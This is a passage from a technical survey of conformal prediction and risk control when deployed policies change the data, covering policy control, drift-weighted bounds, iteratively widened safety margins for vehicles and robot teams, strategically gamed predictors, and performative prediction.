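Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

This time ε measures instability as the average proportional change in the chosen β when one case replaces another. In the example, one more failure among the 100 novel compounds would lower β by about 4%, from 1.74 to 1.68. Most replacements would change β by less, but if every one had an effect of that size, the bound would be 20% + 0.8 × 4%, or about 23%.

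The proof follows the three steps of conformal risk control, using averages with the permutation weights for many rounds of policy change. Another step accounts for how the chosen β varies with the data. This step requires the controlled policy to change smoothly with β. The cap ensures this because changing β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. The earlier theorem of Prinster and colleagues instead requires the losses to be smooth, which depends on the outside world and may be impossible to check.

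### What the guarantee takes for granted

The user must already have a policy whose risk is at most α, such as an earlier deployment or a standard procedure with a long record. A user who knows little can choose a loose limit. If the reference policy is riskier than its users believe, the method has no safe policy to fall back on. The theorem also assumes that the search always finds some β that passes. This is an idealization, because a random log can always contain an unlucky run of failures, but a user can check whether it holds for a given log.

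The reference policy also limits what the system can discover. If the policy never takes an action, the cap keeps that action's probability at zero for every β. If it takes the action very rarely, the log will contain little evidence about it, and the large weight on the imaginary failure will keep β low.

The software needs the probability of each action under every policy involved. A language model that writes a sequence one symbol at a time can compute these by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Many other systems would have to estimate them, which voids the exact guarantee, as it does for weighted prediction sets.

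The environment must also be stationary, meaning that contexts arrive with the same frequencies and actions have the same consequences as when the log was recorded. This assumption excludes settings where people react to the new policy. Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds only on average over contexts and logs.

The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute after several rounds. The software instead treats all past cases as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, so the computation time is proportional to the number of cases. It also uses the largest weight found in a sample of possible actions, although the true maximum may be higher. No theorem covers the method with these approximations, so the support for using it in practice comes from experiments.

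### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The first of the three main experiments tested the search from cautious to bold on exchangeable data, without a change of policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered nearly 5,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into single claims. The software removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. The researchers tried 20 limits from 0.5% to 10% and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

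The share of false claims stayed at or below the limit throughout. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative was the repair that replaces each loss with its highest value at any more cautious setting. The other, Learn then Test, corrects for testing many settings and limits the risk with high probability, which is a stricter aim. The loss here jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, so it doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness condition. The result is therefore evidence that the rule can work when that condition fails. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the measured error rates depend on the accuracy of those labels.

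The second experiment applied policy control to active learning, using data sets on robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending. The researchers marked some cases as infeasible, mostly those with unusual combinations of inputs, which a system looking for uncertainty also tends to pick. They set α at 0.2 and began with 48 cases, about ten of them for calibration. With so few calibration cases, the imaginary failure takes up about nine of the 20 percentage points that α allows, even if all weights are equal.

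The controlled policy kept the rate of infeasible picks at the limit while its prediction error fell. The error was sometimes lower than without control. The experiment's design may have contributed to this, because infeasible picks returned noisier measurements, so a policy that avoided them also learned from cleaner data.

In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial function designed to imitate biological molecule design scored them. A sequence was infeasible if certain symbols appeared next to each other. The researchers trained the reference policy on improvements that a genetic algorithm had found, then optimized it over 20 rounds with a method known for producing many infeasible sequences. Without policy control, the infeasible share quickly rose above 80%. Policy control limited this share, and the user could adjust it by changing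 α.

Moderate control gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the system wasted fewer evaluations. But "moderate" means limits above 60%, so more than half of the proposals could still fail. That may be acceptable when a failure wastes only one laboratory test, but we can infer little from this benefit about settings where failures cause harm.

Prinster and colleagues also compared their method with a standard form of Bayesian optimization that learns the constraint from data. They ran the standard method with three levels of randomness in its choices. With a limit of 40%, its violation rate was far higher at all three levels, and none of its settings corresponded directly to the limit. Adding policy control to the same optimizer brought the violation rate well below 40%, with results that were as good or slightly better.

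## Widening the sets when people or other agents react

Policy control and the weighting methods assume that an action has the same consequences whichever policy chooses it. Pedestrians who swerve because a car now drives closer break this assumption. The distribution of their paths under the new policy is unknown, so nobody can compute a likelihood ratio. The alternative is to assume a limit on how strongly people can react and widen the prediction sets to allow for every reaction within it, so the guarantee depends on that limit being correct.

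### The total variation bound

The simplest limit is a total variation distance. Let P be the distribution of a calibration case and Q the distribution of the test case, and suppose for now that Q doesn't depend on the calibration data. For any given calibration data, the prediction sets are fixed, so "the set contains the true answer" is a single event for a new case. By definition, the probabilities that P and Q give to this event differ by at most the distance between them. Under P, the probability averages at least 1 − α over calibration data. Under Q, therefore,

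coverage ≥ 1 − α − (total variation distance between P and Q)

This holds for any kind of reaction, including one that changes the outcomes of people with identical inputs. It is easy to apply when the limit is known. If the new policy changes the file or outcome of at most 5% of a bank's applicants, the distance is at most 0.05, so a bank that wants 90% coverage can aim for 95%.

But the bound can be very loose. The laboratory's distance of 0.5 guaranteed only 40% coverage, while actual coverage was 70%. Much of the gap exists because the distance compares whole compounds, while coverage depends only on their scores. Hard compounds often have small errors too, so the two distributions of scores overlap more than the distributions of compounds do. With normally distributed errors, the distance between the score distributions is about 0.235, which raises the bound to about 66%. But to calculate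 that distance, the laboratory would need to know the distribution of scores under the new policy, and it could then compute the coverage directly.

If the policy depends on the calibration data, the distance between P and Q isn't enough to bound coverage. When the laboratory took 40% hard compounds after seeing narrow intervals and none after seeing wide ones, P and Q were identical on average, yet coverage was 88.2%. The argument still works if we compare the distributions of whole lists of n + 1 cases under the actual policy and under the old one. Here that distance is 0.2, because the share of hard compounds is always 20 points too high or too low, so the argument guarantees coverage of at least 70%.

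When part of the change is known, weights can correct for it, so the bound has less to cover. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) studies world models, which predict the next state of a physical system from its current state and the action taken. Under the strongest policy change in the paper, ordinary 90% sets covered only 55.0% of outcomes. Weighted sets covered 91.0% with exact weights and 90.9% with learned ones. With learned weights, only the error in the weights has to be subtracted from the coverage guarantee. Weighting works here because the policy doesn't change how the system responds to an action.

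### Giving recent data more weight

Reactions often build up gradually, as when drivers get used to a navigation app. Barber and colleagues prove a bound that suits such drift. Before seeing the data, the user gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent cases, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The method divides the weights by their total and finds the threshold as in weighted conformal prediction. These weights express how far the user trusts each case, so the user doesn't need any selection probabilities. For any data,

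coverage ≥ 1 − α − (sum over calibration cases of weight × swap distance)

The swap distance of a case is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of all n + 1 scores and the distribution of the same list after that case and the test case trade places. If the data are exchangeable, every swap distance is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

The proof uses a position drawn at random from the list, where each position's probability equals its weight. In any list, the scores above the weighted threshold hold at most α of the weight, so the score at the drawn position exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. Moving the test case into that position changes this probability by at most the position's swap distance.

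This example assumes that the cases are independent, the policy changed once, 300 rounds ago, and people reacted immediately. If the weights shrink by a factor of 0.99 for each round back in time, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percentage points, however strong the reaction was. If the change came only 100 rounds ago, the loss is at most 37 points. A factor of 0.95 would reduce that bound to less than one point, but the threshold would then be based on the equivalent of about 39 cases instead of 199. If the distribution instead drifts gradually, by at most ε per round, the loss with a factor of 0.99 is at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), or 200ε.

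Barber and colleagues tested the factor of 0.99 on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target coverage of 90%. Unweighted intervals had 85.2% coverage, while weighted intervals had 89.0% and were about 7% wider. When the model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the unweighted ones.

A policy that learns from the data can make this bound uninformative. Suppose the laboratory starts with random compounds and then measures the one its model ranks highest. After a swap, one of the random compounds is in last place, where the policy would almost never have put it. The original and swapped lists of compounds are easy to tell apart, so their distance is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. The lists of scores may be much harder to tell apart, because a score doesn't identify its compound. But the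 laboratory can't know this without knowing how its model's errors are distributed on the compounds the policy favours.

The weights must also be fixed in advance. If an operator reduces the weight of old data after a run of misses, the weights depend on the data, and the distances in the bound then have to be conditional on the weights. Barber and colleagues say that a user needs only qualitative knowledge, for example that the drift is gradual. Gradual drift may be a reasonable assumption for electricity demand, but the data may change abruptly when a system can replace its policy overnight.

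### Measuring the reaction in metres

Total variation distance is a poor measure of small reactions that everyone shares. If every pedestrian keeps 10 centimetres further from the car and their paths otherwise vary little, the distributions of old and new paths may hardly overlap. The distance is then close to 1 and the bound is useless, although a tube 10 centimetres wider would be enough.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle the loop between the car's safety radius and the pedestrian's path by bounding how far a change in the car's plan can shift that path. Suppose the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would follow paths that are never more than M metres apart under the old and new plans. The pedestrian's largest deviation from the predicted path then grows by at most M. If a radius of q covers 90% of pedestrians under the old plan, a radius of q + M covers at least 90% under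 the new one.

The method applies this repeatedly:

1. Start with a radius known to be safe, even if it makes the car very cautious, and compute a plan that keeps clear of the whole tube.
2. Drive with this plan n times and find the radius q that covers the observed paths.
3. Bound the distance M by which the paths could move under the next plan.
4. Set the next radius to q + M, compute the next plan and return to step 2.

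Step 3 is circular, because M depends on the next plan, which depends on the next radius. One solution is to search over radii, computing a plan for each, until one is large enough for its own plan. A cheaper one assumes that the pedestrian's path moves by at most κ metres for each metre of change in the radius. If q is no larger than the current radius, the smallest safe choice is

next radius = (q + κ × current radius) ÷ (1 + κ)

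In the earlier example, shrinking the tube from 2 metres to 1.2 raised the radius needed for 90% coverage from 1.2 metres to 1.5. If the reaction is proportional, κ is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375. The formula then gives a radius of (1.2 + 0.375 × 2) ÷ 1.375, or about 1.42 metres, which covers exactly 90%. If people react half as strongly, the next round shrinks the tube to 1.34 metres, and later rounds approach 1.33.

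The calibration in step 2 is stricter than usual. With 1,000 runs, it uses the 939th smallest deviation instead of the 901st, so that coverage is at least 90% for at least 95% of possible calibration sets. This 95% confidence applies to each round separately, so over 20 rounds, an average of up to one calibration could give less than 90% coverage.

### The sensitivity constant

κ is the product of two constants. One is the most that the car's commands can change per metre of radius, which the engineers can work out because they wrote the planner, provided that its plans change smoothly with the radius. The other, β, is the most that the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the commands. It depends on four rates at which a difference passes from one time step to the next:

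- a, from the car's position to its next position;
- b, from the car's command to its next position;
- c, from the pedestrian's position to their next position;
- d, from the car's position to the pedestrian's next position.

If pedestrians react only to the car's position, then over T steps

β = d × b × (1 + a + … + a^(T−1)) × (1 + c + … + c^(T−1))

The first sum adds up how far the car can drift from its old path, and the second does the same for the pedestrian. If the pedestrian also reacted directly to the car's commands, that would add another term.

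This constant can grow fast. If a = c = 1, b = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the constant is 0.2 over ten steps and 5 over fifty. If c is instead 1.1, so that differences in the pedestrian's position grow by 10% per step, the constant is about 116 over fifty steps. A bound that large would hardly let the radius shrink. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative even for moderate T, and suggest instead estimating the constants from the steepest changes seen across a grid of radii.

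The estimate makes the method practical, but engineers have to observe reactions at the small radii whose safety they want to establish. The bound also compares one pedestrian with the same intentions under two plans, a comparison engineers can run in a simulator but not on a real street. Under certain conditions, the estimate is a valid upper bound only with high probability, so the overall confidence drops by the probability that the estimate is too low.

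Underestimating κ makes the tubes too narrow. If the engineers in the example believed that κ was 0.1, they would choose a radius of 1.27 metres when they need 1.47. The next round of data would expose the error, but only after the car had driven with the narrow tube. Some reactions have no useful constant. A tiny difference in the car's speed may change whether a pedestrian crosses or waits, and those two paths are metres apart.

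### When the radius settles

Each round has its own guarantee, even if the radius never settles. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) also recalibrate repeatedly as agents react, but aim for validity once the feedback has settled.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that their radius converges, up to calibration error, if κ is below 1/3 and some radius is exactly right for the plan it produces. An error of e in the current radius can shift the paths by κe, and the widening can add another κe. When the radius has to grow, the update also divides by 1 − κ, so the next error can be up to 2κ/(1 − κ) times the current one. This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. When the radius is shrinking, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. The car in the example could therefore settle even though its κ of 0.375 is above 1/3.

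### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first of two simulated tests, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. The target coverage was 90%, and each round had 1,000 runs. With widening, the radius shrank from its safe starting value to about 0.78, the plans scored better on the planner's objective, and coverage stayed at the target. Recalibrating each round without widening made tube coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds, and it recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Methods that calibrated only once used radii of about 0.54 and also ended with tube coverage near zero.

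In the second test, one quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 runs per round and κ set to 0.6. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and about 1 after five, while tube coverage stayed above 90%. This κ is too high for the convergence theorem, but a κ below 1 is enough when the radius is shrinking, as it was here. The test provides little evidence about safety, because none of the methods led to collisions, even those without widening. The other five had learned to avoid collisions with any quadcopter, so they reacted little to the change of policy.

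*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to controllers that respond continuously to the state of a system. It also gives an example where a safety margin computed from accident-free data causes an accident. A quantity x must stay above zero, but the model has the sign of the control's effect wrong, so commands it predicts will raise x actually lower it. The calibration policy issues commands that raise x, so every run is safe. The new controller adds the measured model error as a safety margin. Near zero, it pushes hard in the direction the model predicts is safe, which drives x below zero, and a larger margin makes it push harder. The margin has to be valid for the policy that uses it, and basing its size on the old policy's data doesn't ensure that.

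### Teams of robots

In a team, one robot's safety margin can change the errors of all the others. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) handle this in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* by treating a whole mission as one calibration case. If at least four of five robots must stay within their margin, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' errors. Errors within a mission may depend on each other in any way, as long as the missions are independent. The drawback is that 300 missions count as only 300 cases, however many robots take part.

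Each class of robot, such as ground or aerial, has its own margin. After a batch of missions, the software looks for new margins such that, for every class,

new margin ≥ q + κ × (distance between the new and old margins)

The distance covers the margins of all robot classes, so the bound accounts for ground robots disturbing aerial ones. Here κ limits how much the mission score can rise per unit of change in the margins, and it can be well above 1. If q is above the current margin and κ is 1 or more, no margin satisfies the condition, because each increase raises the required margin by at least as much. The software then returns to the initial margins, which the user must know to be safe. Robots find q by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If they stop early, they still get an upper bound on q, so poor communication widens the margins but doesn't invalidate them.

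In a simulation of six drones sharing a load, Cherenson and Panagou derived κ from the equations of motion and from assumed limits on the disturbances. κ was 0.106 for light drones and 0.324 for heavy ones. No pair of simulated missions with the same random conditions but different margins exceeded these values. The target was for 90% of missions to meet the requirement, and after five updates 99.9% did with light drones and 96.1% with heavy ones.

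In the second simulation, teams of ground and aerial robots moved in formation around obstacles, with κ set to 9.4 and 10.3. With values this high, each update can close less than a tenth of the gap between the current margin and q. The margins still shrank over ten updates, and coverage stayed above 90%. With κ set to zero, as if the robots didn't react, coverage fell below the target after the first update and more robots hit obstacles. Applying the single-robot method to each robot separately also caused coverage for the aerial robots to fall below the target after the fifth update, because the method ignored changes in the other robots' margins. A third simulation, in which robots tracked a moving target, gave similar results.

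### People who game the predictor

Some people react to a predictor in order to change its output. In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024) consider spammers who reword their emails so that the prediction set no longer includes "spam". The method requires that the reaction change only the input and not the true answer, as is the case with rewording. It therefore applies to a loan applicant who rearranges their accounts to look safer, but not to one whose chance of default changes because they got the loan.

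The designer specifies a set of alterations that people might make, including no change. For each calibration case, the method computes the score after each alteration and keeps the largest. If an email's score for its true label, "spam", is 0.2 as written and 0.7 after the most effective rewording, calibration uses 0.7. The rest is ordinary split conformal prediction. The largest score is a function of the input and the answer, so if the original cases are exchangeable, the largest scores are too, and the rank argument applies. With probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains the true answer whichever listed alteration the person makes.

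Spammers respond to the filter's threshold, which the method hasn't computed yet, but the theorem requires a list of alterations that doesn't depend on the threshold. The designer can meet this requirement by including the best response to every possible threshold, though this makes the sets larger.

The designer limits the reaction by modeling what people want and what changes cost them. The designer might assume that a person picks the change with the greatest benefit minus cost, or tries a few random changes, keeps the best and repeats. Csillag and colleagues used both versions in their experiments, with a 90% target. The table gives the share of cases in which an ordinary prediction model's set contained the true answer under every listed change.

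| Data | Model of people's behaviour | Ordinary method | Strategic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at risk of dropping out | Benefit minus cost | 57% | 90% |
| Students at risk of dropping out | Repeated random changes | 49% | 92% |
| Spam | Benefit minus cost | 15% | 91% |
| Spam | Repeated random changes | 29% | 87% |

The strategic method's sets contained about one more label on average, a large increase for emails, which have only two possible labels. Training the prediction model to withstand such alterations roughly halved the increase on both data sets. It also raised the ordinary method's coverage, but only to between 40% and 76%.

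These tests mostly used the same alterations for calibration and evaluation. If people do something that isn't on the list, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between what they do and the closest alteration on it. This distance again ignores how similar the two behaviours are. If the list has a student raising a grade by exactly 5 points and the student raises it by 6, the distance is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any coverage. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend alterations with some randomness, which overlap with nearby behaviour.

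They also varied how many rounds of random changes people made. Coverage held when people made fewer rounds of changes than the designer had assumed, but generally failed when they made more, unless the designer had already allowed for so many rounds that further ones had little effect. Data from before deployment can't show how many rounds to allow for, because nobody yet had a reason to game the predictor.

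## Coverage once repeated retraining has settled

Wider prediction sets protect against reactions that nobody has observed yet. An operator who has time to wait can instead deploy a predictor, let people react, retrain on the new data, and repeat until the predictor and people's behaviour stop changing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as this loop of fitting a model, deploying it, and seeing the distribution shift.

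Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can influence the outcome and still come true, but they didn't show how to find such a forecast.

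### Stable predictors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the feedback with a distribution map D. Deploying a predictor with parameters θ produces the distribution D(θ) of inputs and answers. The map stays fixed, so deploying the same predictor twice must produce the same distribution. This excludes cases where people remember an earlier policy or are still adjusting to the current one.

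A performatively stable predictor is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same predictor. It isn't necessarily the best predictor to deploy, because another one might produce data that are easier to predict.

Some systems have no stable predictor. In one example from the paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

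Retraining does settle if the data react weakly enough. The sensitivity of the map is the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If every outcome rises by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Retraining converges to a unique stable predictor if

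sensitivity × β/γ < 1

Here β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. For the squared error of a single forecast, β/γ is 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most the product on the left. If the product is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In a simulation where loan applicants altered their data to look safer, retraining settled within a few rounds when the sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high.

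### Three coverage targets

Suppose an operator gives everyone the same forecast θ, and the outcomes are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 0.3 + bθ, where b is the strength of the feedback. The operator starts with θ = 0. After each round, they set θ to the mean of that round's outcomes and calibrate on them, using the distance from the new θ as the score. With plenty of data, the 90% interval always reaches 1.645 either side of θ, but the new forecast then moves the outcomes.

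| Round | Forecast, b = 0.5 | Mean outcome | Coverage | Forecast, b = 2 | Mean outcome | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 89.6% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 89.9% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.563 | 90.0% | 2.1 | 4.5 | 23% |

The stable forecast solves θ = 0.3 + bθ, which gives 0.6 for b = 0.5 and −0.3 for b = 2. Each round of retraining halves the distance to this forecast when b = 0.5 and doubles that distance when b = 2, so with b = 2 retraining moves away from the stable forecast even though one exists.

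A claim of 90% coverage can refer to three sets of outcomes. In round 1 with b = 0.5, the interval covers 90% of the old outcomes, on which the operator calibrated it. It covers 89.6% of the outcomes that the deployed forecast produces, and it would cover 88.5% of the outcomes at the stable point, where their mean is 0.6. People who rely on the current forecast need coverage on the data it produces. Coverage at the stable point matters to an operator who expects the system to be there most of the time.

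Freezing the forecast and recalibrating restores 90% coverage on the data that forecast produces, for any value of b. With b = 2, the interval would have to extend 1.92 on either side of the forecast in round 1, 2.48 in round 2 and 3.68 in round 3. The intervals widen because the forecast falls further behind the outcomes, but each is valid until the next retraining.

### The cost of coverage at the stable point

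Mahrous and Di Pietro study coverage at the stable point. They define the sensitivity L as the most that the total variation distance between the data distributions produced by two predictors can grow per unit of distance between the predictors. In their lending model, if a loan changes the chance of default by λ and at most a share B of applicants falls within each unit of score, L is at most λB. If λ = 0.05 and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then B = 1 and the bound is 0.05.

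Their transfer theorem applies when retraining has ended within a distance ε of the stable predictor and the operator has then calibrated on fresh data. On data from the stable point,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Lε

The final predictor's data are at most Lε in total variation from the data at the stable point, so coverage falls by at most Lε. If L is 0.5 and ε is 0.04, the loss is at most two percentage points. This argument works for any L, but a large L makes it harder for the operator to make ε small in the first place.

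Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is at least 1, no method can guarantee informative, valid sets at the stable point in every environment, however many cases it collects. A set is informative if it sometimes excludes at least one answer. The proof uses two environments with no inputs, where the answer is 0 or 1 and the predictor announces a probability θ of a 1. The true probability is θ + δ in the first environment, up to a maximum of 1 − δ, and θ − δ in the second, down to a minimum of δ. The stable predictions are 1 − δ in the first and δ in the second.

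Suppose the operator can collect 10,000 cases and δ is 0.00005. If the operator announces 0.5, the expected number of 1s is 5,000.5 in the first environment and 4,999.5 in the second, while chance typically moves the count by about 50. No other θ reliably distinguishes the environments either. Yet at the stable point almost every answer is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so the only informative valid set is {1} in the first and {0} in the second. A method that can't tell the environments apart must either return both answers or risk being wrong. If the operator can collect more cases, a smaller δ creates the same problem.

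When L is below 1, the problem is solvable but can take much more data. Suppose L is 0.9 and the probability of a 1 is 0.089 + 0.9θ in one environment and 0.091 + 0.9θ in another. The stable probabilities are then 0.89 and 0.91, so the set {1} misses a 90% target in the first environment and meets it in the second. These stable probabilities differ by 2 percentage points, but at any given deployed θ the two environments differ by only 0.2. Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many cases.

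In general, the required sample size grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the "price of performativity".

### Retraining and then calibrating

They also give two algorithms, which share the same outline:

1. Deploy the current predictor and collect a batch of cases.
2. Fit the next predictor to that batch, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
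3. Deploy the final predictor, collect a new batch, and calibrate on it.

The first algorithm chooses from a finite list of predictors and keeps the last one it fits. It needs the extra condition that any predictor with nearly the lowest loss is also close to the best one. Its guarantee requires a sample size that grows with 1/(1 − L)³, which is 8 for L = 0.5 and 1,000 for L = 0.9. The second algorithm works with continuous parameters. It ignores the early rounds and averages the later predictors to reduce the noise from small batches. Its required sample size grows with 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ = Lβ/γ.

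The number of rounds may be a tighter limit than the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, the first algorithm calls for 14 rounds of retraining when L = 0.5 and 88 when L = 0.9, plus one round for calibration. A bank that waits five months in each round to learn who defaulted would need about six years when L = 0.5 and 37 years when L = 0.9. The distribution map would also have to stay the same throughout.

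Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the second algorithm on real credit data with simulated manipulation by applicants. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of intervals calibrated on historical data fell well below the 90% target. The algorithm's coverage stayed near the target, but its intervals were much wider. Only the algorithm had fresh calibration data, so the experiment can't show how much the repeated retraining contributed.

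Simulations with the normal model separate the effects better. The researchers found the smallest sample that brought coverage to within two percentage points of the target, for slopes from 0 to 0.7. The results lie close to the line

cases needed = 107/(1 − b)² + 97

This line gives about 200 cases without feedback, 525 for b = 0.5 and almost 1,300 for b = 0.7. At b = 0.5 the sample grows by a factor of 2.6 instead of 4 because part of the required number of cases doesn't depend on feedback.

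To test the transfer theorem, they also deployed forecasts at chosen distances from the stable one. Coverage stayed above the bound when the slope times the distance was at most 0.3. The bound was very conservative, though. With b = 0.5 and a forecast 0.6 from the stable one, the bound is 60%, while actual coverage is about 86%.

In the two environments from the impossibility proof, the algorithm usually failed. With 5,000 or more cases, it failed in every run, almost always by returning both answers.

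### What the threshold at 1 means

The impossibility result concerns the worst case. An operator who knows the form of the reaction can sometimes find the stable forecast even when the reaction is strong. In the normal example with b = 2, two rounds are enough if the operator knows that the mean outcome is a linear function of the forecast. A forecast of 0 gives a mean of 0.3 and a forecast of 0.3 gives a mean of 0.9, so the slope is 2 and the stable forecast is −0.3.

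The result also does not rule out valid sets for the predictor in use. If the operator announced a probability of 0.99995 in either of the two hard environments, the answer would be 1 at least 99.99% of the time. The set {1} would therefore be valid and informative, even if the operator didn't know which environment it was. This prediction isn't stable in the second environment, where retraining would lower it slightly, but the set remains valid for as long as the operator keeps the predictor.

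L also depends on the unit used to measure distance between predictors. If a bank expresses its cut-off on a 550-point scale instead of from 0 to 1, L becomes 550 times smaller, although the applicants behave as before. The same rescaling would bring L below 1 in the two hard environments without making them easier to tell apart. Mahrous and Di Pietro describe L < 1 as necessary and sufficient for finite lists of predictors, but the threshold is meaningful only when combined with a condition on how far a change in the data moves the retrained predictor. In the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, β and γ account for this movement, and the units cancel.

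The slope b in the normal example is also not the same as L. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and slightly different means, the total variation distance is about 0.4 times the difference between the means. A slope of 2 therefore gives an L of about 0.8, which is below the threshold, but each retraining still moves the forecast further from the stable one.

This example contradicts the convergence step behind the second algorithm, which would give ρ = 0.8. The step comes from a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that limits the Wasserstein distance, but the proof applies it to a limit on total variation. The step is sound if all possible cases lie within a distance of 1 of each other, as they do when the only answers are 0 and 1, because the Wasserstein distance then can't exceed the total variation distance. When outcomes are unbounded, the Wasserstein distance can be large even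 if the total variation distance is small, so the user needs a limit on both.

The paper's example of people who alter their data to influence a classifier contains a similar confusion. The paper derives L from how far people move their features, but the total variation distance can be close to 1 even if everyone moves only slightly, as with the pedestrians who all keep 10 centimetres further away.

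### When the threshold itself moves the data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, keep the model fixed and adjust only a threshold λ. People may respond to the threshold itself, as loan applicants might when a bank changes the predicted risk at which it approves loans automatically. As in conformal risk control, raising λ makes decisions more cautious and never increases the loss.

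The procedure starts at a setting with zero loss, such as sending every application to a human. In each round, it collects data under the current threshold and then moves to the lowest λ for which

measured loss at λ + allowance for sampling error + τ × (current threshold − λ) ≤ α

The last term allows for the shift in losses that changing λ can cause. The user must choose τ at least as large as the true sensitivity, the most that the distribution of losses can shift per unit change in λ.

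Suppose the limit is 10%, the allowance for sampling error is two percentage points, τ is 0.5 and the current threshold is 0.8. Moving to 0.7 requires a five-point allowance for possible reactions, so the measured loss at 0.7 must be at most 3%. Moving to 0.75 requires only 2.5 points, so the measured loss there can be as high as 5.5%. Once the system has moved to 0.75, new data show how people reacted, and the allowance for reactions resets to zero. Several short steps can therefore reach thresholds that one long step could not.

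With a probability the user chooses, the risk stays at or below α in every round and ends within a chosen margin of α. Unlike plain retraining, the procedure can reach a good setting without passing through an unsafe phase. It works with feedback of any finite strength, but a larger τ means smaller steps and more rounds. If the batches are too small for the chosen margin, the procedure stays at the safe starting point.

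Li and colleagues tested this on credit data, where the loss counted automatically approved applicants who later fell seriously behind on payments. In the simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough for approval. The limit was 30%, the margin was 8.2 percentage points, and each batch had 2,000 cases. The procedure met its target for every τ above the true sensitivity and for some values below it. The researchers could check in their simulator that the sensitivity was at most 1.38, but a real bank would have to estimate it from what it knows about applicants.

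Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that controlling a risk in this way doesn't generally give coverage. But Li and colleagues explicitly allow prediction sets and a loss of 1 for each miss, which makes the risk equal to one minus coverage. A technical gap remains because their theorem requires the loss to change continuously with λ, and this loss jumps between 0 and 1. In the credit experiment, they replaced a similar jump with a very steep ramp.

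### Safety margins that converge

*Who Moved My Distribution?* describes a method for finding a stable safety margin for a vehicle driving among others that react to it. The vehicle first drives without a margin for prediction error. The software measures the errors, computes a conformal margin from them, moves the current margin most of the way towards it, and repeats the process. The margin converges if the product of two constants is below 1. One constant limits how much the vehicles' paths change in response to the margin, and the other limits how much the computed margin changes in response to the paths.

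Moving the margin only part of the way at each update can prevent overshooting. Suppose a full update turns an error of 1 in the margin into −1.5 after the others react. Moving halfway gives an error of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and repeating this converges. But if a full update turns an error of 1 into 2, moving halfway still gives 1.5, and no partial step in that direction can shrink the error. In the normal example with b = 2, smaller updates would therefore only slow the forecast's divergence.

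The researchers compared repeated calibration with a single calibration that used the same total of 1,000 runs. The table shows the share of individual predictions for which the true position was outside the margin, and the share of runs in which the vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

| Test and method | Allowed misses | Actual misses | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, single calibration | 15% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
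| Two vehicles, repeated calibration | 15% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Three vehicles, single calibration | 10% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, repeated calibration | 10% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, repeated calibration and retraining | 10% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Ignoring the reaction made the margins too large with two vehicles and far too small with three. Repeated calibration brought the miss rate close to the allowed rate in both cases, though it was still too high with three vehicles. The guarantee is stricter than what these figures measure, because it applies to the largest error over a whole run, not to the average prediction.

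The process is also unsafe at the start. With no margin, 43% of the two-vehicle runs ended in a collision. In the three-vehicle test, the margins seemed to settle after four rounds, but without retraining they began to change again when run for more rounds by the researchers, who concluded that the fixed point was unstable. A small change from one round to the next is therefore weak evidence that a system has settled.

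### Calibrated probabilities under any feedback

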